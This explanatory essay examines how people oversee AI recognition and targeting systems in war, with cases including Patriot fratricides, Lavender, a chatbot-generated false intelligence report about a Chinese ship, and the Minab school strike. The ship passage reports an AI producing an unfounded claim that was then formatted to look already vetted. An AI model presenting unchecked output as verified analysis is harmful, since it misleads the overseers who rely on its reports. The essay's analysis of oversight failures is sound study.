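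The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and both men in the Tornado died. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the track when the aircraft's path changed. The crew had completed their training, but it had focused on generic threats rather than on Iraqi ones or on recognising false alarms.

On 2 April, a Patriot battery misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down near Karbala, killing the pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre recounts that a headquarters officer ordered the launchers readied but gave no order to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired by itself once the launchers were ready. The officer thought the system still needed a person's approval, but the crew could only veto a launch, and had a few seconds to do so.

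A US Defense Science Board task force found in a 2005 report on Patriot's performance that crews operated the system largely in automatic mode and that the Army had trained them to trust its software. This was dangerous because coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Patriot engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Even a very low rate of false alarms could therefore endanger more friendly aircraft than there were missiles to stop.

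John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot in its early years, returned to study it after the shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he put much of the blame on the Army for years of giving the machine more of the work and training crews in fixed drills, which left them without the expertise to judge when the machine was wrong. Hawley also argued that people are bad at watching a system that seldom needs them, so assigning an operator does not by itself give people control over it. Horowitz and Kahn likewise describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and continued because organisations relied on automatic settings by default.

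A more alert crew might still have shot down the Tornado, because it would have had no other evidence to check the label against. Rest and vigilance help only if the operator has such evidence and enough time to use it.

### Showing reliability by condition

One remedy is to show the operator how often the system has been right in similar conditions. Next to "rocket launcher, 0.81", the screen might show that 12 of the last 40 such labels on snow-covered farmland with known ground truth were correct. This gives the operator a reason to look again, which a general accuracy figure of 90% would not.

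In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested volunteers in a simulated infantry fight. The volunteers used an aid that recognised friendly soldiers but labelled everyone else "unknown", which could mean an enemy or a friend whose equipment had failed. Those who were told how reliable the "unknown" label was relied on it more appropriately than those who had to find out for themselves.

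The West Point cadets responded to information about reliability too. They changed their answers after 8.5% of recommendations from an adviser described as extensively tested, and after 4.6% of those from one described as still in training. The matched members of the public treated the two almost the same. But the correctness of the advice was randomized, so the well-tested adviser was no more reliable. The cadets trusted the description, and an operator would probably trust an outdated reliability figure in the same way. When a unit moves to a region with a lower base rate, it should remove the old figures from the screen until it has new ones.

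In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, information about testing had less influence on people who distrusted AI in general. Figures attached to detections also cannot help the operator with objects the system missed. For those, the screen could show the detection rate in the present conditions, for instance that the model finds only half of the launchers under nets. The operator would then know where a lack of detections is weak evidence that nothing is there.

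### Limits on load and shift length

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI that had graded student tests. Each had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out where the AI was weak and look there, or to concentrate on borderline cases. That may be a sensible use of 20 minutes, but like routing detections by confidence, it misses errors where nobody expects them.

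Military queues can be just as long. If a proper check takes three minutes, a team of 20 can check 400 targets an hour. At the Army leaders' goal of 1,000 an hour, either the unit needs 50 people or somebody has to decide which 600 targets will wait each hour.

People also tire of approving requests. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" among users of software agents, who click through so many requests that they stop reading them. They recommend rotating overseers and training people to recognise the signs of fatigue. Airport security in the European Union already rotates its officers, who normally look at X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time. The evidence for that limit is weak. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) found that professional screeners kept up their detection performance for an hour, although those who worked without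 breaks felt more distress. Military units would do better to measure their own operators' performance over a shift than to adopt the airport limit.

More time per image is not enough to overcome the rare-item effect. Becker and colleagues list several failed attempts to make people search more thoroughly, including a compulsory delay before answering and an eye tracker that showed people which parts of the display they had not looked at.

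A second look may do more. *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) reports that people miss 5 to 10% of clearly visible targets, largely at random, so somebody who misses a target once is not much more likely to miss it when the same display appears again. If each look misses 10% and the errors are independent, two looks together miss only 1%. The errors may not be independent when targets are rare, because two people who expect to find nothing can both give up early. Becker and colleagues report mixed results from experiments in which two people searched for rare targets, and note that a second reader is expensive.

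### Inserting known test cases

People often miss things they seldom see, so a unit can show its operators more of them. Many countries require airports to do this with a system called threat image projection. It places a picture of a gun or a bomb in the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and when the screening officer spots it, the screen shows that it was a test. Airports use the results to monitor their officers, and those whose monthly score falls below a standard must take remedial training.

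Becker and colleagues tested whether such inserted cases also improve the search itself. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T that appeared in 10% of 250 displays, once with 50 extra test displays and once without. For about half of the students, the tests were scattered among the other displays and all contained a T. For the rest, the tests came in one batch in the middle, and only half contained a T. Students received feedback after every test. Both arrangements helped them find more of the Ts in the other 250 displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. In an eye-tracking experiment, inserted cases raised the share of targets found from 68% to 76%, mainly because the students looked sooner at shapes that resembled the target they had seen most often in the tests. A further experiment suggested that the benefit came less from the feedback than from the impression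 that targets were common.

The benefit did not extend to other targets. In an experiment with 160 students and two possible targets, T and O, students whose test displays contained only one of the letters became better at finding that letter but not the other. A unit that inserts only pictures of its enemy's standard launcher should therefore expect no improvement on radars or on a new type of launcher. The unit needs to insert pictures of varied targets, but even these will not prepare operators for an object that nobody thought to include.

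Other studies are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the rare-item effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases, or "catch trials", does not improve sensitivity over double screening, so a unit with enough staff for a second reader may gain nothing by using test cases instead.

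Test cases can also look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, note that some threat images projected into X-rays of baggage look artificial, which could undermine the method. A launcher pasted into a drone photograph with its shadow on the wrong side would mostly train operators to notice misplaced shadows. Using archived photographs of real objects with established ground truth avoids this problem, if the unit has enough of them.

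Suppose an analyst spends five hours checking images that the model left unmarked. At 30 seconds each, that is 600 images, with one object in each. At the miss rate of the strict threshold in the earlier example, about two of those objects should be military. At Becker and colleagues' ratio of one test for every five real displays, the unit would insert 120 test images, which would add an hour of work. One test for every 20 images would add only 15 minutes, and the analyst would then see a military object about every 20 images instead of every 300. Nobody has shown that so few tests work with military images, but a unit could find out by comparing shifts with and without them.

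When an operator accepts or rejects marked detections, tests for errors of commission have to include some detections known to be wrong, such as a drilling rig marked "rocket launcher". Inserting only correct detections would strengthen the operator's habit of accepting them.

The software must reveal each test as soon as the operator has answered and keep it out of the target database. Otherwise a fictional launcher could end up in a strike plan. Operators who know about the tests may also mistake a real launcher for a test, so they should treat every image as real until the software identifies it as a test.

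### Training on real failures

The Patriot crews had practised recognising threats but not false alarms. Training for a recognition system can avoid this gap by using the system's recorded mistakes. Trainees would review old detections with known ground truth, some correct and some wrong, and look for objects in the photographs that the system had mislabelled or missed.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, found some support for this with students who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Students who had seen an automated aid make wrong diagnoses during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been told that it could be wrong. A warning in a manual is therefore not an adequate replacement for experience of the aid's errors.

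General lessons about AI may backfire. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, the estimated chance of switching to the AI's answer was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the overconfidence of beginners in other fields. The survey measured what people already knew, not the effect of training, and following the AI's advice was a mistake only about half the time. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of a one-hour briefing that leaves operators feeling well informed about AI.

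Operators also need to keep the skill of reading images without help. Mitchell and colleagues recall an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice people get in the work they must take over when it fails. An analyst who joins a unit after it has automated its image search may never learn to tell a rig from a launcher. Regular sessions with the model's boxes switched off would maintain this skill and reveal some of the objects the model misses.

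Crews' training on a model's failures goes out of date when engineers install a new model, because the new one will make different mistakes. Crews who have learned that the old model confuses rigs with launchers may watch rigs closely and overlook the new one's errors.

### Goals an overseer can meet

No operator can carry out an order to "make sure that no wrong detection gets through", and such an order mainly determines who will be blamed when one does. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of oversight that gives people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. They argue that an organisation must give each overseer specific tasks and the time, information and authority to do them. They also separate the person who checks single outputs from those who look for patterns over weeks. An operator on one shift should not have to work out whether the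 model is drifting.

Participants in the workshops run by Faas and colleagues asked for much the same things: a clear account of their responsibilities, insight into what the AI does well and badly, a meaningful part in the work and contact with colleagues. The four workshops were small and dealt with exam grading, and Faas and colleagues did not measure whether people catch more errors when their job is better designed. Gaube and colleagues' framework is also an untested proposal. Both the workshop findings and the framework fit what happened to the Patriot crew, who had the nearly impossible task of telling missiles from aircraft in a minute without a working radio picture.

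An achievable goal for the operator of a recognition system would specify how much work to do and to what standard. In one hour, the operator might check 20 detections against a second source of evidence, at two minutes each, examine 30 randomly chosen images without any marks, at 30 seconds each, and spend the remaining five minutes reporting labels that the system repeatedly gets wrong. If the system delivers 60 detections an hour, the unit needs three operators, or the commander has to decide which 40 will go unchecked and accept responsibility for them.

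The 30 unmarked images would rarely contain a real military object. At the miss rate in the earlier example, an operator would find one about every 11 hours, even with perfect attention. A supervisor who judges this work by the number of launchers found will soon cancel it, so the goal should be the number of images examined, with inserted test cases to check whether the operator is still looking.

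## Confirming an assessment before anyone acts on it

Two minutes per detection, as in the last example, may be enough to decide whether a detection stays on the map, but it is rarely enough to decide whether to fire. Most detections never lead to an attack, so a unit can save its most thorough check for the few that somebody proposes to act on by attacking, sending a patrol or boarding a ship.

### The procedure

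A reviewer answers six questions and writes down the answers. In the farmyard case, the record might look like this 50 minutes after the drone took its photograph:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is the claim? | An enemy rocket launcher is standing in this farmyard now |
| What is the source? | One drone photograph, which the recognition model labelled "rocket launcher, 0.81" |
| How old is it? | 50 minutes; the target database's record of the farm is two years old |
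| What independent evidence agrees? | None so far |
| What would show the claim to be wrong? | Drill pipes, a water tank or fresh mud beside the truck |
| Who signs? | The reviewer, with the time, a list of what they examined and an expiry time |

Writing the claim as a full sentence shows how much of it lacks evidence. For the claim to be true, the truck must be a launcher, belong to the enemy and still be there. The photograph provides only weak evidence for the first of these and none for the other two.

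The reviewer has to trace the source of an assessment back to the original data. If a report cites a database entry, and the entry cites a detection in a photograph, the report still rests on that one photograph. NATO forces grade intelligence with a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. They reserve the 1 for information confirmed by other, independent sources, so a photograph from an excellent drone can be graded A for its source and still not get a 1 if no other source confirms what it shows.

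The acceptable age of an assessment depends on the object. A launcher can drive away in minutes. Bridges and buildings stay where they are, but a building's use can change.

The fifth question comes from a long tradition in intelligence work. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, recommended in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) that analysts list the rival explanations and look for evidence that rules some of them out. A long cylinder on a truck could be part of a launcher, a crane or a drilling rig, so seeing it again in a sharper picture doesn't help the reviewer tell which it is. A stack of drill pipes would nearly rule out the launcher. The reviewer should write this entry before looking for more evidence, because it is easy to explain away a stack of pipes after deciding that the truck is a launcher.

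The analyst signs for what the object is, and someone else decides whether to attack it. Matthew Fecteau, a US Army lieutenant colonel writing in a personal capacity, points out in *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (Global Security Review, 2026) that Army doctrine leaves commanders with final authority over targets and acceptable risk. Commanders can use that authority well only if the record shows what the analyst did not know, so the form needs an "unconfirmed" option as well as "confirmed" and "rejected". In the farmyard case, the analyst should choose "unconfirmed", and the drone should go back to take a picture from a lower angle.

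### Independent evidence

A second look at an image helps when the first person overlooked something, because lapses of attention are largely random. It helps much less when the image itself is misleading. If a rig looks like a launcher from above, for example, the second person is likely to mistake it for one too.

Suppose 100 launcher detections await confirmation and 50 are wrong. A second recognition model examines the same photographs. It agrees with 48 of the correct detections, but also with 45 of the wrong ones, because it mistakes the same long cylinders for launchers. Of the 93 detections that both models support, 52% are correct, barely more than the original 50%. Now suppose that a listening post searches for the radio traffic of launcher crews instead. It picks up such traffic near 40 of the real launchers and, by coincidence, near five of the other vehicles. Of these 45 detections,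 89% are correct. Although the second model missed only two launchers and the listening post missed ten, the model is nearly useless as a check because it repeats most of the first model's mistakes.

Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer whom Keating gives as most people's idea of a human in the loop, had independent evidence to consider. In 1983 a satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a handful of missiles. Petrov judged the report false, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles, and ground radars did not pick up any. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds triggered the false warning. The reflections might also have triggered a warning from a second satellite of the same kind, but they would not have produced a radar echo.

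An assessment needs a separate check even after long surveillance. On 29 August 2021, US forces in Kabul followed a white car by drone for about eight hours, mistook its driver, who worked for an aid organisation, for a bomber, and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Each hour of video seemed to add evidence because the crew interpreted all of it in light of the same suspicion. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, who reviewed the strike, blamed confirmation bias among other causes and recommended assigning someone in the strike cell to challenge the prevailing view.

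Evidence can also be less independent than it appears. If a colleague entered the farm in the target database as a launcher site because of last month's detection, the entry will seem to support today's detection. Two intelligence reports may come from the same intercepted call. A radar image and a photograph come from different sensors, but if software compares both with signatures taken from one mislabelled vehicle, both can be wrong for the same reason. The reviewer has to trace each piece of evidence to its origin and count the separate origins instead of the reports.

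### Judging before seeing the label

People checking an assessment tend to reach the answer they expect. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, the FBI searched its database for a fingerprint that Spanish police had found on a bag of detonators. The computer returned 20 similar prints, and an examiner decided that the match was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Two more FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert agreed. Spanish police then matched the print to an Algerian man, and the FBI apologised to Mayfield, who had spent two weeks in custody. In 2006, the US Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI's verifiers had known the first examiner's conclusion. The inspector general also noted that searching a very large database is likely to turn up a confusingly similar print from the wrong person. Signature libraries have the same problem, so confirming a match can become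 harder as a library grows.

Dror, Charlton and Péron tested how expectations affected five experienced fingerprint examiners in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (2006). They gave each examiner a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match about five years earlier, but said it was the pair from the Mayfield case. Four of the five changed their answer. Three said the prints did not match, and one could not decide. The sample was very small and the misleading story was unusually strong, but the examiners were experts and the prints had not changed.

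For a recognition system, the remedy is to show the reviewer the photograph with a box around the truck, but without the label or the score. The reviewer records what the object is and how sure they are before the software reveals the model's label and score, such as "rocket launcher, 0.81". The reviewer may then change their answer, but the record keeps both answers. If they differ, the case needs other evidence. Because a box suggests that the object is suspicious, some boxes should surround objects that the model classified as harmless.

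This takes longer than clicking "accept", as does finding independent evidence, and a mobile launcher may leave in the meantime. Suppose launchers stay in one place for an hour on average and are equally likely to leave at any moment. The chance that one is still there after t minutes is then e^(−t/60), which is 92% after five minutes and 61% after 30.

A commander with the same 100 detections, half of them wrong, could order a five-minute look at the labelled photographs. If this check catches five of the 50 errors and rejects no real launchers, the unit attacks 46 launchers and 45 other vehicles. With a 30-minute wait for the listening post, it attacks 24 launchers and five other vehicles. The slower check spares 40 more vehicles that are not launchers but lets 22 more launchers go. Few commanders could defend choosing the faster check unless the launchers were about to fire. If a drone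 can keep watching each vehicle during the half-hour, the unit can follow launchers that move and avoid losing most of them.

### What a check can catch

A reviewer can catch only the errors that the check can reveal. Suppose a system has made 100 wrong identifications, and a reviewer checks each object for one trait that every real target has. If 90 of the misidentified objects also have this trait, the check can catch at most ten of the errors, however careful the reviewer is.

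The errors that reach a reviewer are especially likely to share the obvious traits of real targets, because the model selected them for resembling targets. Checking whether the vehicle in the farmyard has a long cylinder on its back would not expose a rig mistaken for a launcher, since a rig has one too. The check would rule out a bus, but the model rarely mistakes buses for launchers.

A second trait helps if checking for it catches errors that the first check missed. If 30 of the remaining 90 errors have that trait too, the two checks together can catch 70. Designers can find such traits by studying the system's past mistakes. If most of those mistakes involved drilling rigs and cranes, the reviewer should look for drill pipes and hooks. The list of traits needs updating with every new model.

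### Lavender

The best-known allegation of an inadequate check concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. It used data such as phone contacts rather than photographs, but it too returned a probable match for a person to confirm. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine in April 2024, citing six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers.

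According to +972, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. The army approved wide use of the lists after staff checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found about 10% of the identifications wrong. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each case before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their military wings. Keating, quoting the magazine, writes that the personnel often served as a "rubber stamp".

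According to +972, the people wrongly identified included relatives of militants, people with the same name as a militant, people who had acquired a militant's old phone, and police and civil defence workers whose communications resembled those of militants. Checking that the target is a man would catch the error if a militant's wife were using his phone, but not if his brother were. If we assume that 90% of the people wrongly identified were men, the check could remove at most a tenth of the errors. A 10% error rate across all 37,000 people means 3,700 wrong identifications, of which at least 3,330 would remain.

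A longer check would have been possible in principle. Checking 37,000 cases takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or 18,500 hours at half an hour each. A team of 100 analysts working eight hours a day could finish the longer check in a little over three weeks, though half an hour might still be too little time to establish whether a stranger belongs to an armed group.

The Israeli military denied the account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful.

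The two sides flatly disagree about what Lavender is. They may be describing different things when they discuss the checking, since the military cited its directives and the officers described what they did. Logs showing how long reviewers had each file open, and how many they rejected, would do much to settle the dispute over checking, but the military has not published any. Until it does, the 20 seconds and the 10% rest on detailed but anonymous testimony that outsiders cannot check.

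### The Chinese ship report

A more recent case involved a chatbot. According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026), an intelligence report circulated across the US military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military prepared to intercept the ship. One of CNN's sources later called the report "entirely false".

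*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the fullest retelling of how the error arose. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence related to the ship's manifest, or cargo list, into a chatbot. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look like the product of ordinary analysis.

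Aircraft were already in the air and, according to two of the sources, armed personnel were preparing to board when officials took a closer look at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. The second question in the procedure calls for going back to the original data, but these officials did so only after others had begun to act on the assessment.

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Nobody has explained publicly what the chatbot got wrong, whether it misread the manifest or drew a false conclusion from the intercepts. It is also unclear why the officials looked again. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's questions, according to Schuler. Schuler attributes the wrong identification to the chatbot, while the summary of The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes it to the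 analyst. Both articles repeat CNN's account, which rests on four anonymous people, so they do not confirm one another.

The second use of AI deserves as much attention as the first, because readers are less likely to ask where a formatted report came from than a raw chatbot answer. The report looks as if somebody has already checked. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their data or explain its uncertainty. Schneider thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident while seeing less of where the data comes from. If every report had to name its original sources and mark any sentence that software wrote or inferred, the first recipient would have had a reason to check. Schuler cites a CNN report that US military and intelligence organisations have no single standard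 for verifying AI-generated information.

### The legal duty to verify

In *The End of the Loop*, US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) objects that the phrase "human in the loop" sets no minimum quality for the human's involvement. It covers an officer who spends 20 seconds on a file as well as one who spends a day. DiNapoli would replace the phrase with a standard of meaningful human control, which people can exercise at several stages of a system's design and use.

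The law of armed conflict does set a standard, though a loose one. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, is not a civilian or a civilian object, and does not have special protection, as a hospital does. The attacker must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

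When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A crew with a minute to stop an incoming missile is therefore required to check less than a staff with a week to plan an attack on a warehouse. A commander who sets a quota so high that the staff has only a minute to check the warehouse would have trouble arguing that more checking wasn't feasible. Technology can also raise the standard, because a search of other sensors' records that once took days may now take seconds.

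The protocol binds the more than 170 states that have joined it, including the United Kingdom, Australia, China, Russia and Ukraine. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. The International Committee of the Red Cross concluded in a 2005 study that the duties to verify and to cancel are also customary law, which binds every party to a conflict, including armed groups. The United States has criticised that study's methods, but the Pentagon's Law of War Manual requires feasible precautions to reduce harm to civilians. In a 2006 ruling on targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court required thoroughly verified information about a person's identity and activities before an attack.

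Within an armed force, the duty to verify falls on whoever plans or decides on the attack. The United Kingdom declared that the duty to cancel an attack extends only to those with the authority and practical possibility to do so. An analyst who discovers the drill pipes may have neither, so the unit needs a quick way for that analyst to reach someone who has both. These duties bind people, so software cannot take them over.

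Boarding a neutral ship is not in itself an attack, so Article 57 probably did not require anyone to verify the report about the Chinese vessel. The episode is a good reason to apply the same procedure to any action that could start a fight, whether or not Article 57 requires it.

### The dispute over speed

Supporters of AI in targeting argue that it gives people more time for judgement. Fecteau rejects the idea that officers approve strikes in seconds without meaningful review, saying that analysts still verify the intelligence, lawyers review it and commanders decide, while work that used to take a large staff weeks now takes fewer people minutes. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), also accepts that AI processes information faster than any human team can, but it describes the effect as shorter decision cycles rather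 than longer checks.

At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, two days before CNN published its story, critics warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), listed five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, including Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, and none from the Pentagon. One witness was Joe Chapa, who had published an essay in 2024, while he was a defence official, asking people to stop saying "human in the loop" (cited by DiNapoli).

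Both sides could be right about different units. Suppose a unit's ten analysts work a total of 80 hours a day. Without AI, each assessment takes four hours to prepare and half an hour to check, so they complete about 18 a day. With AI, preparation takes five minutes. If their commander still wants 18 assessments a day, they can spend more than four hours checking each one. If the commander now wants 400, they have seven minutes to check each one. AI saves the same preparation time per assessment in both cases, but the commander's quota determines whether any of that time goes into checking.

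A force the size of the one that fought Iran could also manage to confirm every target it strikes. The Pentagon's figures for that war imply an average of about 340 targets a day, which at 45 minutes each would take 255 hours, or 32 eight-hour shifts. The roughly 1,000 targets of the first day would have needed about 94 shifts, but planners can check fixed targets in the weeks before a war. Those checks may be out of date by the time of the attack, so somebody has to repeat at least the questions about age and current use. The workload becomes unmanageable when analysts must also confirm the far larger number of recommendations that never lead to a strike.

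More time does not guarantee a better check. Fecteau warns in Global Security Review that reviewers may come to validate the model's logic instead of challenging it. He notes that people had reviewed satellite images before the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Ten minutes with a source the software never used could achieve more than four hours rereading the evidence it selected.

A unit can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by having a separate team examine a random sample of proposed targets, using independent evidence and without seeing the system's labels. Suppose the team examines 200 targets from the past month and finds 20 of them wrong. If the regular reviewers had rejected only two of the 200, they caught at most a tenth of the errors. The commander should then change what the reviewers check if they had an hour for each case, but should start by changing the quota if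 they had only 20 seconds.

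## Getting a correction into the target database

If a reviewer rejects a proposed target but nobody corrects the database entry behind it, the next planner who opens the entry will read the same wrong description. In the best-documented case of this kind, an American intelligence analyst noticed the error and wrote it down more than six years before a missile hit the site, but the people choosing targets never saw the note.

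### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been inside the base's perimeter. A wall separating the two was built between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). An image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026).

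Reported death tolls range from about 150 to nearly 200. The most careful count is by Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian deaths in war and identified at least 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children. In April an Iranian prosecutor replaced an earlier figure of 168 with 156. Some sources still give higher figures. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites Iranian state media's toll of 168 children and 14 teachers, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports at least 175 deaths, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gives about 180.

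Within two weeks, US investigators had reached the preliminary conclusion that an American missile hit the school by mistake during strikes on the base. Officers at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, had created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article.

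Egypt Independent reported that the full findings went to Central Command in April. Members of Congress demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, when *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reviewed the war's first nine months. The Associated Press (2026) noted more than 120 days after the strike that the administration had not directly accepted blame. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has gone only as far as testifying that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

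Most information about how the error arose therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, CNN or the New York Times. Many other articles repeat those three outlets' reports, so a claim that appears in ten places may come from only one or two people. The satellite images are stronger evidence because anyone can examine them.

### A note outside the official record

The fullest account of the lost correction is a June 2026 Bloomberg article by Katrina Manson, who also wrote the book on Project Maven. InoSMI's *Обо всем знали* (2026) is a Russian translation of it, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises the same reporting. An intelligence analyst studying possible future targets in Iran noticed that a site recorded as a naval base had become a school. The analyst noted the change in a digital intelligence tool, in 2019 according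 to one of Manson's sources. The tool was not linked to the official target database, and the information never reached commanders.

The New York Times had reported earlier that the analyst told one other person that the building looked like a school. One of CNN's sources said that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes but that the findings never reached the database. These accounts are compatible, and in all of them the official entry stayed the same.

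That entry was in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), a 1980s system that the DIA runs. People still type in much of its content by hand. According to Manson, at least two other databases where analysts record what they see in images have never been connected to it. An analyst who records a change in one of them has to make sure that somebody also enters it in MIDB. If nobody does, the two records disagree without anyone noticing.

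*27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* suggests how the school came to be listed in the database as a military site. Each installation in MIDB has a Basic Encyclopedia number that identifies it, and the essay assumes that the whole Minab compound got one before 2013, when the school building was still part of it. If so, the wall that later separated the school from the base left two places under one number. To correct this, somebody had to redraw the boundary of the base and create a separate entry for the school, because changing a word in the existing entry would not have been enough.

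The DIA has been developing a successor, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), which is meant to take in new data with much less typing. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the project in 2020. It pointed to long-standing deficiencies in the existing system, according to The Decoder, and recommended that the DIA make a comprehensive plan for involving the agencies and commands that would use the new one. In the summer of 2026 the changeover was still years behind schedule. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws and the delay, the DIA did not address them directly and referred instead to the thorough work of its analysts.

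Similar lapses preceded Minab. In the mid-2010s, some target data for Syria was 10 to 20 years old, a former senior intelligence official told Manson, and staff worked double shifts and weekends to update the system by hand. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, the intelligence agencies set out to refresh several thousand outdated targets there. They had to obtain new satellite images and other intelligence, and the critical updates alone took more than a year.

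The same failure has happened without AI. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to hit a military supply agency nearby. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that none of the databases used to check targets contained the embassy's correct location, although the embassy had moved there about three years earlier. An intelligence officer who doubted that the building was the supply agency had phoned colleagues before the strike, but no one stopped it.

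### Checks that reused the old evidence

Other people looked at the Minab entry after 2019. According to a letter to the defense secretary published by Senator Kaine's office, the site "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

US doctrine has two separate checks, which news reports tend to confuse. Validation establishes whether striking a target would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement. Vetting establishes whether the intelligence about the target is accurate. A target can pass validation even if the information about it is false. The record described a naval base, which is a lawful target, so a lawyer who read only the record had no reason to object.

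Vetting should have exposed the error, but it is optional. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but nobody has said publicly whether that review included vetting. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 it was hard to find people to fill the jobs.

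*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that reviewers normally make a final check that each target is legitimate 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for software to compare satellite images of the site pixel by pixel. Whether anyone asked for this at Minab is unknown. This process can miss a change to a site because the comparison that would reveal it happens only if someone already suspects it.

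According to the New York Times, the planners' images had not been updated for seven years. If that is right, the images in use in February 2026 dated from about 2019, at least two years after the wall went up and a year after the picture that showed the playground. Their age would then not fully explain the error, and reviewers may have looked at the school without recognising it. Someone who opens an entry headed "naval base" can easily mistake painted lines in a walled yard for a parade ground, just as an operator who has read "rocket launcher" sees a launcher in the drilling rig. A review by someone who had not yet read the label would have helped more than a newer image.

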